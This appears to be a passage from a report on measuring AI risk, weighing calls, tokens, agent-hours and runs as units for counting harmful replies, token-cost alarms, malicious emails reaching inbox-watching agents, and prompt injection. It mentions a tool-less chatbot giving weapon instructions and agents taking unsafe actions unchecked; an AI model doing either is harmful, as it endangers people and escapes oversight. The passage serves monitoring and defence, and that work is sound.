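Calls are a better unit than consequential actions when the reply itself is the danger. A chatbot without tools can give a novice instructions for a weapon in one reply, without any payment or deletion that a log could record. For this reason, the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues measured are per call. Calls also suit a filter that reviews every reply, although only the harmful replies count as demands on it.

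If the loss is the bill for running the system, tokens are the obvious unit to count. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, the programming problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. At Claude Opus 5's price of $5 per million input tokens, the difference is about $35 a run before any discount for repeated text. Token counts can also serve as an alarm. The runs that used the most tokens in those experiments had more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, and models generally used more tokens on problems that none of them could solve. A run that suddenly uses ten times its normal number of tokens is worth checking, even if the company would never calculate its accident rate per token.

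Agent-hours fit dangers that arrive over time. An agent that watches an inbox all night is open to malicious emails whether or not it does any work. If one such email arrives per inbox every 1,000 hours, 50 inboxes should get 50 in that time, however many calls the agents make. Hours also measure how long damage can continue. If an agent has misunderstood its task and nobody checks on it for three hours, the delay and the agent's speed together set a limit on how much it can do.

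Runs work best as the unit for errors that persist within a run, such as a misread instruction that spoils every later step. They are also a better basis for measuring uncertainty when unsafe actions cluster, as they did in AISI's test. For prompt injection, the company can narrow the unit further and count only runs in which the agent read the hostile text, as Lia and Dipta did. It would then have to log what its agents read as well as what they do.
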